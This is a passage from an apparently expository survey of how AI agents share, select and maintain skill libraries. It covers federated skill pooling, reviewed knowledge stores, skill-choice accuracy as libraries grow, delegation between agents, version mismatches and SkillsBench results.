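edit the client sends:       δᵢ  = g(Lᵢ, Bᵢ, ρᵢ)
library after the round:     Lᵢ' = Apply(Lᵢ, Δᵢ)
```

`Lᵢ` is the client's current library, `Bᵢ` is its recent trajectories, and `ρᵢ` is its model and harness. The client's own model performs `g`, which turns the trajectories into an edit, `δᵢ`. The edit lists files to add, replace or delete, and includes the task's score and a one-sentence reason. The server then sends back an update, `Δᵢ`, which can differ for each client.

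An agent on the server writes these updates using a table it keeps, with a row for each kind of work and a column for each client. Each cell records whether the client can do the work reliably, has just found a way to do it, has a skill that fails, or has no working skill. The agent also keeps notes on how each model behaves. For example, it noted that Qwen3.6-Plus did well with short numbered steps but that long explanations confused it. When one client solves a problem, the agent can copy the solution into another client's library or rewrite it to suit that client's model.

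Kimi K2.5 benefited from Qwen's experience in this way. One planning task gave 598.24 as the total of a week's overdue work and new demand. Working alone, Kimi entered the full 598.24 as overdue work and then added the 98.24 of demand, counting it twice. The skill it had developed by itself contained only a check of the total at the end, while the skill it received from the server contained a rule to subtract the demand first. Qwen had written that rule for week 4 of an earlier task and later reworded it to cover whichever week came first.

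Unlike the SkillClaw experiment, this one tested pooling directly, by comparing it with agents that revised their own libraries alone. There were three clients, and each attempted 166 office and data tasks in 20 families. (The benchmark is called SkillFlow but is not the skill-search study of the same name.)

| Clients | Average gain over working alone |
| - | - |
| Three copies of GLM-5, all in Claude Code | 8.4 points |
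| Qwen3.6-Plus, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, all in Claude Code | 5.8 points |
| The same three models, each in a different harness | 4.8 points |

In the two mixed groups, each client solved between 5 and 11 more tasks. These gains are useful but modest next to the paper's headline figure of 44.4%. That figure comes from one client on one task family, where Kimi went from solving four of nine tasks to eight. The gains in the mixed groups may also be somewhat inflated, because an appendix mentions "the run that supplied the best performing cell", which suggests that at least some scores are the best of several runs.

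Yang and colleagues also tested whether the clients needed separate libraries. On five of the families, with 41 tasks per client, they had the server write one skill per family for all three models. Converting their percentages into tasks solved gives:

| Client | Working alone | One shared skill per family | Separately adapted skills |
| - | - | - | - |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| GLM-5 | 20 | 23 | 27 |
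| Kimi K2.5 | 16 | 18 | 23 |

The shared skills helped GLM-5 and Kimi a little but did not help Qwen. Most of the benefit came from adapting the skills to each client, which added 9.8 to 12.2 percentage points. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because the numbers are small and the shared version also lacked the server's notes on each client. These five families were also unusually favourable to pooling, with gains more than twice the average for all 20.

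Adaptation did not prevent every bad transfer. GLM-5 had written a table of field names for comparing two sets of records, covering shops, schools and a few other domains. The server gave the table to Kimi but not to Qwen. On a task about data-centre hardware, Kimi found no matching row and used generic names such as `removed_ids`, although the task called for `decommissioned_servers`. Qwen took the names from the task and passed.

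### Privacy and cost

The two systems make different compromises.

| | SkillClaw | FederatedSkill |
| - | - | - |
| What leaves the user's machine | Full session records | Proposed edits, with a score and a short reason |
| Who gets which skills | Everyone gets the same library | Each client gets its own |
| Test before release | Runs the old and new versions | No trial run of the merged skill |
| Measured privacy | No figures | 5.08% of sensitive details appeared in edits |
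| Measured cost | No figures; the nightly tests use extra tokens | Clients' cost per solved task fell by 11–37% |

Yang and colleagues checked their edits for 1,123 sensitive details from the trajectories, such as file names, prices and account numbers. About 5% could be found in or inferred from the edits, compared with 52% for ordinary summaries of the same trajectories. They also planted six fake personal identifiers in nine trajectories, and none appeared in the edits. These results are encouraging, but they don't guarantee privacy, because the protection depends on a model following its instructions to leave such details out. Edits are short and readable, so a cautious user could inspect one before sending it.

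The savings came largely from smaller libraries. Working alone, Kimi added warnings to its planning skill after each failure until the file had 207 lines. The pooled version had 134 lines and led to twice as many solved tasks. However, the cost figures cover only the clients. A fair comparison would also include the server's agent, which uses a model every round.

FederatedSkill doesn't try out edited skills, which is a real weakness. The score attached to an edit comes from the run that inspired it, before the skill was changed. SkillClaw's nightly test could catch a badly written edit from a successful run, and nothing in FederatedSkill's design rules out a similar test on the client's own machine.

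### One general library or several branches

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence on what to pool. It introduces AFTER, a benchmark with 382 workplace tasks, 22 skills and six technology jobs, such as data scientist and project manager. The benchmark can test a skill on a different model or in a different job.

Belikova and colleagues found that skills built from several models' trajectories scored 73.1% when tested across models, while skills built from a single model's trajectories scored between 36.0% and 59.4%. They fixed the number of trajectories for each skill, so the difference probably comes from variety, not more material. A procedure that several models arrive at is less likely to depend on one model's habits, which caused the worst transfer failures described in the previous section.

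This result may be consistent with the poor results for shared skills in FederatedSkill, because the two studies made different comparisons. Belikova and colleagues compared pooled skills with skills from one source, whereas Yang and colleagues compared them with skills adapted to each client. Both results would hold if a pooled skill were usually better than one borrowed from a single model but worse than a pooled skill later adapted to the client. An experiment comparing all three kinds of skill would test this explanation.

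Variety did not help every method of writing skills. In another test, Belikova and colleagues had five systems revise document, spreadsheet and presentation skills using either one training task or five. The system Hermes raised scores on new tasks by 18.0 points when it used five training tasks, but lowered them by 1.4 points when it used one. Two of the five systems did slightly worse with five tasks than with one.

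The PDF skill transferred less well between jobs than the cross-model result might suggest. Project managers' agents used it to prepare executive summaries, while data scientists' agents used it to extract data for analysis. Revising the skill with experience from the same job raised scores by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists. Using one job's revised skill for the other lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. A plausible cause is that the two groups wanted different things from the same kind of file. These figures cover only one skill and one pair of jobs, so they may not be typical.

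These results favour pooling experience from different models doing the same job, but call for caution about pooling across jobs. A library could have one general version of each skill plus *branches*, separate versions for particular jobs or models. Belikova and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a lighter alternative in which the general skill stays fixed and each job or model gets its own short introduction. Their software already keeps rejected revisions as inactive branches, so a version that fails the general test remains available to someone with different needs.

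### Systems in which agents propose and others approve

SkillClaw and FederatedSkill update their libraries without human approval. In two other systems, agents propose changes, and a reviewer checks them before they enter the shared collection.

The first, Mozilla.ai's *cq*, stores *knowledge units*, which are smaller than skills and each hold one lesson, with a summary, an explanation and a recommended action. A typical unit might record that a payment service returns errors with a code that normally means success. An accompanying skill contains instructions to search the store before starting unfamiliar work and to propose a unit when the agent learns something that would save another agent time. Agents can also confirm a unit that worked or flag one that is wrong. Mozilla.ai's *Introduction* to cq includes installation instructions for seven coding agents, including Claude, Codex and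 Cursor, so agents on different models can use the same store.

Much of this is already running, though cq is still at version 0.x. People can keep units on their own machine, run a server for a team, or use Mozilla.ai's hosted service, where each user has a private collection. A person has to approve a proposed unit before other agents can retrieve it from a remote store. Any agent can also search a public collection, the Global Commons, but so far only Mozilla.ai supplies its contents. The launch announcement, *cq exchange*, explained that outsiders could not yet nominate units. Community nominations and separate spaces for organisations are still on the roadmap.

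The draft *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, March 2026) describes the full plan. Lessons would move from one agent's store to its organisation's after one review, and to a public store after another. Nominating a lesson would leave the original in place, so the organisation could keep using it even if the public reviewers rejected it. The public reviewers could also combine several nominations. In Wilson's example, three companies each report that a payment service sends the same notification more than once, and a reviewer turns their reports into one general rule about ignoring duplicates.

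The draft also proposes reputation scores for contributors and cryptographic proofs that would let an agent vouch for a lesson without revealing private details. Wilson acknowledges that reviewers can judge whether a lesson looks correct and generally useful, but can't recreate the conditions in which the agent learned it.

*SkillFab* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a public service from researchers at Peking University and elsewhere, handles whole skills and works much like an open-source software project. An agent first searches the registry. If nothing suitable exists, it opens a request, and another agent or a person can write the skill and submit it. A maintainer, who may also be an agent, examines the exact files and approves them, rejects them or asks for changes. Approved skills go into the registry with their version history, and anyone who finds a fault can open a new request.

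All of these steps work in running software. In one demonstration, Xu and colleagues took a skill for identifying a computer's operating system from request to publication. In another, they submitted an improved version of an existing skill, which a maintainer reviewed and published as version 0.2.0 while version 0.1.0 remained available. They have not yet measured whether the process saves effort or produces better skills. Reviewers don't have to run the skills they approve. This protects them from harmful code but doesn't show whether a skill helps, so the team has put performance testing in a separate project.

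### Two conflicting edits

Suppose the company from the first section now uses Agent A to write outage reports for its engineers and Agent C to write them for customers. Step 4 of `incident-report` tells both agents to mark each cause as confirmed or suspected. After one outage, A drops a weak suspicion to keep its report short, and the engineers lose a day because the suspicion was right. After another, C's report names a supplier as a suspected cause, and the supplier turns out to be blameless. Each agent proposes a new line for step 4:

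```
A: Include every suspected cause, with the evidence for it.
C: Leave out suspected causes.
```

Both edits are right for the reports that led to them, and whoever maintains the skill has to decide what to do with them.

The worst kind of merge keeps both lines. The skill then contradicts itself, and different models may resolve the contradiction in different ways. A better merge finds the condition that separates the two cases:

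```
4. Fill in assets/template.md.
   For engineers, include every suspected cause, with the evidence for it.
   For customers, include confirmed causes only.
   If the reader is not clear from the request, ask.
```

This keeps a single copy of the skill, and each agent reads only a few extra words. It works because an agent can usually tell from the request who will read the report. The maintainer also has to know why each agent wanted its change, which isn't clear from the proposed lines. SkillClaw's evolver could find the reason in the session records, but FederatedSkill's server would have only the one-sentence explanation attached to each edit.

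Branching would create two skills, perhaps `engineer-incident-report` and `customer-incident-report`. Neither agent would read instructions meant for the other, and the customer version could have its own template and tone. But both skills would contain steps 1 to 3, so any correction to the severity scale would have to be made twice. If both were installed on the same agent, their descriptions would have to be distinct enough for the model to choose the right one. FederatedSkill could avoid that choice by giving A and C different versions under the same name.

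Rejecting C's edit leaves the shared skill suited to engineers, and customers keep reading about unproven suspicions. In cq, a rejected nomination leaves the original in place, so C could keep its edit in a private copy, in effect an unofficial branch. SkillClaw would store the rejected version without deploying it, so C would keep making the same mistake. Rejection makes more sense when the skill was not at fault, for example if step 4 had already told C to leave out suspected causes and C had ignored that instruction.

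| Decision | Engineers' reports | Customers' reports | Copies to maintain |
| - | - | - | - |
| Keep both lines | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | One |
| Merge with a condition | Complete | Safe, if the agent knows the reader | One |
| Branch | Complete | Safe, if the agent has the right version | Two |
| Accept A's edit, reject C's | Complete | Still name suspects | One, plus any private copy |

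The conditional merge is the best choice for a difference this small. A branch would be worthwhile if the two kinds of report came to differ in most steps, or if one model kept following the wrong half of the merged instructions.

An automatic test could easily lead to the wrong choice. Suppose 90 of the company's last 100 reports were for engineers and 10 for customers, and 70% of each kind were acceptable. If A's edit raised the figure to 80% for engineers but lowered it to 40% for customers, the total would rise from 70 acceptable reports to 76. The edit would pass a test of overall success, even though most customers' reports would now be unacceptable. Scoring the two kinds of report separately would reveal the drop for customers before the new version reached either agent.

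## Choosing skills and dividing work

Even with a well-kept library, an agent has to choose a skill for each task and, if the task needs several, work out how they fit together. It may also be able to delegate the work to a specialised agent. If it picks the wrong skill, it follows instructions meant for a different task. If it combines skills badly, it may start a step before its input exists. Delegating needlessly adds the cost of running a second agent, which may return something the first can't use.

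### Choosing by description

A model normally chooses among installed skills using only their names and descriptions. The choice is easy when only one skill covers outages. But if other teams add `outage-summary`, `postmortem-writer` and `customer-incident-report` to the company's library, a request to write up last night's outage fits four descriptions.

Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured how accurately models choose skills as a library grows. Li generated 200 artificial skills, five in each of 40 categories, and drew libraries of 5 to 200 skills from them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received each library's skill descriptions and a task written for one of the skills, and had to reply with that skill's identifier. Both chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but about 20% of the time with 200.

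Li fitted a curve to the results:

```
accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N / κ)^γ)
```

`N` is the number of skills, `α` is the accuracy with a small library (about 0.97), `κ` is the library size at which accuracy falls to half of `α`, and `γ` sets how steeply it falls. The estimate of `κ` was 92 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. The fitted curve declines fairly smoothly and is already near 70% accuracy at 50 skills, although Li describes a sharp drop past a critical size.

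The way Li built the libraries suggests a simpler explanation. Libraries that draw more skills from the pool contain more from the same category. The last column below shows the expected score of a model that always finds the right category and then guesses among the skills in it.

| Skills in the library | Accuracy in Li's tests | Right category, then a guess |
| - | - | - |
| 20 | Above 90% | 83% |
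| 50 | About 70% (from the curve) | 61% |
| 100 | About 43% (from the curve) | 39% |
| 200 | About 20% | 20% |

The match is close enough to suggest that the models could usually tell what kind of skill a task needed but struggled to choose between similar ones. Li's next experiment supports this. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When Li replaced these with ten pairs of similar skills, such as one for sums and one for averages, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. With ten groups of three, GPT-4o scored 70%, while GPT-4o-mini scored 37%, which is barely better than picking at random within the right group.

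A library of 200 skills may therefore work well if each does a different job, but having four skills for outage reports causes trouble in a library of any size. Li's thresholds aren't reliable limits for current agents, because both models date from 2024 and had to answer with only an identifier. An agent today can reason about the choice, open a skill, and try another if the first doesn't fit.

Li added each skill's full instructions to the list shown to the model, in versions of about 30, 100 and 300 tokens, and accuracy hardly changed. These instructions came from generic templates, though, so they contained little to distinguish one skill from similar ones.

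The model chose more accurately when it first picked a group of related skills, then a skill within it. In libraries of 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. Some errors in this test would have been harmless, because the groups contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and Li counted only one as correct. A company with real duplicates would do better to merge them than to sort them into groups. If two similar skills are both necessary, their descriptions should explain the difference. The description of `incident-report`, for example, could add "for engineers" and name the skill to use for customers.

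### Combining several skills

After an outage, a company may want a report, a notice to customers and slides for the next board meeting, each of which uses its own skill. The agent then has to choose the right skills and decide what order to do the work in. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) built AgentSkillOS to do both, as described in *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*.

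AgentSkillOS first sorts the library into a tree. The researchers set five top-level categories, such as data processing and software development. A model then reads the skills' names and descriptions, proposes smaller categories within these five, assigns each skill to one, and splits any category that is still too big. When a task arrives, the model works down the tree, collects every skill that might help, and cuts the list to at most eight. The user can add others.

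Next, a model divides the task into steps, gives each step a skill, and records which steps need the output of another. The result is a *directed acyclic graph*, a plan in which arrows lead from each step to those that depend on it, with no loops. For the outage it might look like this:

```
put events in order ───┐
                       ├──→ write report ──→ write customer notice
count the customers ───┘
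```

The two steps on the left can run at the same time, but the report can't be started until both are finished. The prompt for each step lists the files from earlier steps, the output to create, and how later steps will use it. AgentSkillOS offers three plans: one for the best quality, one for the most work in parallel, and one for the fewest steps.

Li, Mu and colleagues tested the system on 30 tasks, such as making an animation and a handout for a calculus lesson. A model judged pairs of results in both orders and recorded a tie if its preference changed with the order. The paper converts these judgements into scores from 0 for the worst system to 100 for the best, separately for each library size. Claude Code with the whole library scored 48 at 1,000 skills and 17 at 200,000, but because of the rescaling this doesn't show that it got worse. The share of comparisons each system won, with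 a tie as half a win, is easier to interpret:

| System | 200 skills | 1,000 skills | 200,000 skills |
| - | - | - | - |
| AgentSkillOS, best quality | 75% | 66% | 67% |
| AgentSkillOS, most parallel | 56% | 56% | 63% |
| AgentSkillOS, fewest steps | 54% | 49% | 52% |
| Claude Code with the whole library | 38% | 47% | 38% |
| Claude Code with no skills | 28% | 33% | 31% |

The quality plan led at every size. The shares depend on the opponents, so they are better for comparing systems within a column than across columns. The largest test is less demanding than its size suggests, because AgentSkillOS put only the 10,000 most-installed skills in the tree, along with any the user had chosen, and searched the other 190,000 by similarity of description. A company's own skills have no public installs, so they would enter the tree only if the user added them.

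Li, Mu and colleagues separated the value of the plan from the value of the search by giving Claude Code exactly the skills that each task's designers had in mind. It still did clearly worse than the quality plan, which used skills found by search. Giving the quality plan the designers' skills improved its results only a little. The search therefore seems good enough, and most of the remaining gain comes from organising the work.

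It is uncertain how much of that gain comes from the graph itself. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the skills and wrote the plans for AgentSkillOS, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 did everything in the Claude Code comparisons. The quality plan also had extra stages for preparation and refinement, which probably used more computing. A fairer test would let Opus write an ordinary to-do list for Claude Code and give both systems the same budget. The designers also picked good skills first and wrote the tasks around them, so skills mattered more in these tasks than they would in everyday work.

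### Loading a skill or delegating the work

An agent can ask another agent to do a job instead of loading a skill to do it itself. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for such requests, including between agents from different companies. Each agent publishes an *Agent Card*, which describes what it can do and how to contact it. The caller sends a task, may receive progress updates, and then gets a result. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this "opaque execution" because the caller doesn't see the other agent's plan, prompts or tools.

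Agent Cards list "skills", but in A2A a skill is a service that the agent offers, so a directory of A2A agents can list thousands of skills without having any files to download. Agent D, the company's data-analysis agent, could advertise a skill called "count customers affected by an outage". Another agent could request a count but couldn't install the skill, because the card contains no `SKILL.md`.

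| | Load a skill | Delegate to another agent |
| - | - | - |
| Context | The instructions and all the material stay in the agent's context window | The caller sees only the request and result, but the other agent lacks the earlier conversation |
| Permissions | The agent needs its own access | The other agent uses its access |
| Private data | The agent reads the raw records | The other agent can return only the answer |
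| Cost | One agent's work | A second agent's work, plus messages |
| Accountability | One log and one operator | Two logs, perhaps in two companies |

Permissions often determine whether an agent can use a skill itself or has to delegate the task. Loading a skill gives an agent instructions but not access to data. Agent A can't open the customer database, so it has to ask D for the count, while B and C can query the database themselves. If the records belonged to the company's hosting provider, the provider would probably refuse to give out a login, and delegation would be the only choice.

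Delegation can protect private data, but only if the agents are careful about what they share. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate files and separate employers had to work together. The agents ran in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor on models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some pasted whole files into their messages when a single fact would have been enough. In one case, a supplier and a client agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the supplier's agent had revealed a confidential explanation of what caused the fault. A company could reduce this risk by having a program, not the model, decide which fields an agent can send.

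Loading skills into one agent usually takes fewer tokens and less time than dividing the work among several. Xiaoxiao Li replaced small teams of agents with a single call to GPT-4o-mini that worked through the team's roles in order. The single call used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long on average. Accuracy fell by 2 points on school mathematics, rose by 4 on questions that need several facts, and stayed the same on programming, where the test checked only that the code was valid Python. Li expects a single agent to reproduce a team's behavior only if the team's agents can take turns, share all their information, and run the same model. Mixed groups of agents often don't meet the last two conditions.

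Mistakes are also easier to trace when an agent loads a skill than when it delegates to an outside agent. If C misreads `impact.md`, the company can find the mistake in C's log, but if an outside agent returns a wrong number, the log may contain only that number. Xiong and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives a "Low Risk" assessment and has no way within the protocol to demand proof of which data the other agent analysed. The protocol also doesn't undo half-finished changes when a task stops partway. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that some failures can't be assigned to any one agent, so organisations have to govern the whole system. They should make someone responsible for the combined result before the agents start work.

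A sensible default is for an agent to load the skill and do the work itself. It should delegate only for a specific reason, for example when the task needs access it lacks, involves records it shouldn't see, or can be split into parts that run in parallel.

### When a team does better

The most careful comparison of single agents and teams is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It tested 260 combinations of benchmark, model and team structure, using the same tools and prompts throughout, and tried to give single agents and teams equal computing budgets. In an *independent* team, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, one agent assigned and checked the work. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debated. A *hybrid* team had both a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

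| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
| - | - | - | - |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | About 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | About 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | About 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% |

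The financial tasks suited teams because they were easy to divide. One agent could read the news, another the company's filings, and a third could look at its operations, while the coordinator combined their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft meant looking up a recipe, moving the materials and pressing "craft", and each step depended on the one before. Teams split this work into jobs such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and used up their budget on messages. Across the study, centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

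Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule held in 15 of 16 checks on the software and command-line benchmarks. But decentralised teams gained a little on office tasks, where a single agent already scored high, and teams gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where a single agent scored low. The statistical evidence that extra agents help less as the single agent improves also weakened when the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems to be the better guide to whether a team will help.

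Newer models would score above 45% on more of these tasks, which strengthens the case for using a single agent for those tasks. But people also give newer models harder work, and a team of agents may still suit a long job with separate parts.

Research has found no single best team size. When Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent on web-development jobs was lowest with about eight agents, although total token use kept rising as agents joined. Tokens per agent can fall simply because each agent does a smaller share of the job.

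### Teams of different models

The limited evidence offers little support for the idea that models with different strengths will cover for each other in a mixed team. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on the web-research benchmark, some with models from one company and some with models from several. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than centralised teams made up only of the strong model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher, and the researchers attribute most of that gain to the stronger model in each team.

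Centralised teams did better with strong workers and a weak coordinator than the other way round. With Anthropic's models, this arrangement even beat a team of all strong models, by 42% to 32%, though the other two companies' models didn't show the same gain over all-strong teams. The finding runs against the common practice of making the best model the coordinator, but it comes from only one benchmark.

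These experiments mostly mixed strong and weak models with the same general training. They didn't test a team in which each model has skills suited to it that the others lack. For the company with `incident-report`, the evidence supports using a second model when it is clearly better at some part of the work, but gives little reason to add one just for variety.

### Errors at handovers

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) identified 14 kinds of failure in seven multi-agent systems, and its dataset now contains more than 1,600 runs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an analysis of about 200 runs that attributed 42% of failures to the system's design and instructions, 37% to misunderstandings between agents, and 21% to poor checking of the result. Many failures would therefore remain even if agents communicated better. The models were from the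 GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so the percentages are out of date, but the same types of failure still occur.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found these coordination problems in much newer models. Agents often failed to contact a colleague who had the missing document unless the task named that colleague, even though a directory of the other agents was available. In a competition case, one agent wrote that an expert's report was "not provided", but another agent had it and no one had asked for it. Lead agents also submitted their work before replies arrived, and did so more often in larger teams. In contract negotiations, teams of four agents scored lower than teams of two.

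Most worryingly, the researchers found no case in any of the runs of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but if one wrongly claimed to have no web access, the others believed it and stopped trying to use it. The researchers relied partly on automatic labelling, so they may have missed a few exceptions. They also can't separate the effects of the model from those of the harness, because each harness ran only models that suited it.

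An unchecked error can grow as it passes along. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the last one gave a confident probability. In another case, agents that criticised each other's forecasts talked a correct minority out of its view. (Agents can also make the same mistake without talking at all, which is a separate problem.)

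Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times. This widely quoted figure estimates how much extra work errors cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records, but is easy to misread as an increase in failed tasks. Single agents failed 53% of tasks and independent teams failed 63%, or about 1.2 times as many. Centralised teams, in which the coordinator checks each answer, had an amplification figure of 4.4 and failed about as often as single agents.

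Checks work best when the agents can't skip them. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw verification only where the system required it, for example when a program compared two outputs and rejected them if they differed too much. For the outage report, a script could reject any customer count larger than the company's total.

### Two versions of one skill

A handover can fail even when both agents do exactly what their instructions require. Suppose the company publishes version 2.0 of `incident-report` with two changes:

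| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
| - | - | - |
| Severity | From 1 (minor) to 4 (critical) | From 1 (critical) to 4 (minor) |
| Affected customers | Counts client companies | Counts individual users |

Agent A has version 2.0. Agent C still has version 1.0, because nobody updated its copy. One night an outage cuts off 40 client companies with 6,000 users between them. A writes the internal report and sends C this record for the customer notice:

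```
severity: 1
affected_customers: 6000
```

C looks up severity 1 in its own copy of `severity.md`, finds "minor", and writes a short notice about a minor fault affecting 6,000 companies, when the fault was critical and affected 40. A's report is correct under version 2.0 and C read the record correctly under version 1.0, so testing either agent alone would find nothing wrong. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, so checking each component can't replace checking the whole system.

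*Version pinning* means keeping an agent on one exact version of a skill until somebody decides to change it. If the company pins both agents to version 2.0, they will share the same definitions. Agent Skills has no standard version field, but an author can put a version number in the free-form metadata. A stricter method is to pin a particular saved state of the code repository or, in Google's registry, a revision that nobody can alter.

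Agents that work together need to be pinned to the same version. Pinning agent A to version 2.0 and agent C to version 1.0 would make the mismatch permanent. Pinning also can't make two models interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way, and the company can't control which version an outside agent uses.

An explicit output format helps in those cases, because it puts the meaning into the record:

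```
format: incident-record/2
severity: critical
affected_companies: 40
affected_users: 6000
```

C no longer has to look up what "1" means or guess what counts as a customer. If C's software accepts only `incident-record/1`, it can reject the record and alert someone before C writes the notice. But a rule that severity must be a whole number from 1 to 4 would have accepted the original record, since 1 is valid in both versions.

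A program should enforce the format, because models don't always follow one. Xiong and colleagues describe an agent that writes a sentence in a field meant for one of a few fixed values. In *MASLab* (2025), formatting problems caused more than half of one agent team's failures on two of three benchmarks. That team ran on Qwen-2.5-14B, a small and now old model, so current agents should do much better. The format should still be simple enough for the weakest model in the group.

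A correctly formatted record can still contain a wrong number. If D's database query missed half of the affected users, A and C could have the same version of the skill, exchange a valid record, and tell customers the same wrong figure. To catch the error, someone would have to compare the count with a second source, such as the number of users whose logins failed during the outage.

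## Skill quality and upkeep

Agreeing on a version and an output format doesn't help if the skill itself is unreliable. A reliable skill has four separate properties:

1. It triggers when it should, so the agent loads it for the tasks it suits and ignores it for others.
2. Its procedure is right.
3. It gives consistent results when agents repeat the same task.
4. It stays right as the world changes.

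A skill can have three of these and lack the fourth. Suppose the company's agents load `incident-report` after every outage, its procedure is sound, and its severity scale is up to date. In step 4, the agent must mark each cause as confirmed or suspected, but the skill has no rule for deciding which. Given the same log three times, an agent might call a disk failure confirmed twice and suspected once. The skill fails only on consistency, and one more sentence could fix it, such as "Call a cause confirmed only if an engineer has reproduced it."

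Average scores can hide this kind of fault. A skill with a 70% success rate might always succeed on seven of ten tasks and always fail on the other three, or it might have a 70% chance of success on each task. In the second case, an agent that does the same task three times has a 34% chance of getting it right all three times.

### Curated skills on SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) measured how much skills help on professional tasks, and several experiments in earlier sections reused its tasks. The current version has 87 tasks in eight fields. Each comes with instructions, a sealed-off computing environment, one or more curated skills, and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. The instructions never mention the skills, so an agent has to find and load them itself. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempts every task three times with the skills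 installed and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs.

The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The average gain was almost the same (16.2 points) in the February version, which had 84 tasks and seven combinations. The current version includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken.

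Ten of the 87 tasks account for nearly half of the total improvement from skills. Their pass rates rose by 67 percentage points on average, compared with about 10 for the other 77. In one of the ten, the agent uses US river records to find places at risk of flooding. Agents passed it 1.9% of the time without the skill and 68.5% with it, because the skill names the standard statistical method and explains how to run it.

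The benchmark also tests skills under favourable conditions. In February, its review criteria required tasks to be "significantly easier with Skills", and the team chose skills from the top quarter for quality. Someone who installs an average public skill for an average task should expect a smaller gain. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) similarly criticises the field because most tests give an agent the right skill and no memory of earlier work. It proposes a benchmark in which agents choose from a whole installed library, but so far presents only the design.

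Three of the models ran both in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and in their own maker's harness:

| Model | Gain in OpenHands | Gain in its maker's harness |
| - | - | - |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8 points | 19.7 points (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.1 points | 18.2 points (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.0 points | 24.8 points (Gemini CLI) |

The transfer studies lacked this kind of comparison, in which the model and the skills stay the same. Chance could explain part of these differences, but all three are in the same direction. Triggering is a likely cause, since Li and colleagues saw agents in some harnesses acknowledge a skill and then carry on without using it.

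Scores from different papers that use SkillsBench are hard to compare. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that some of the benchmark's tasks had been replaced since two earlier papers used it, and that the instructions, skills or environments of others had changed.

### When skills do harm

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the skills. The losses were small, at most 7.4 points (four fewer passes in 54 attempts), so chance could explain many of them individually. The run records are better evidence that skills can do harm, and Li and colleagues found three patterns in them. Some skills prescribed a heavy procedure where a simple one would have worked. Others replaced a better method the model would have used by default, or required a specialised tool that the agent couldn't debug when it failed. Li and colleagues recommend that a skill state when it applies and offer a simpler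 fallback.

Averages across models also hide some of the harm. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the 87 tasks with three models in three harnesses. On 32 tasks, the same skills helped some of the nine model-harness combinations and hurt others. With nine results per task, chance would produce some mixed outcomes, but in the run records, agents again struggled to carry out a procedure that their skill recommended.

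Li and colleagues also tested skills that agents wrote for themselves. In one session, an agent studied the task and wrote a skill without solving the task. An agent then attempted the task in a fresh session with that skill installed.

| Model and harness | No skill | Self-written skill | Curated skills |
| - | - | - | - |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
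| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

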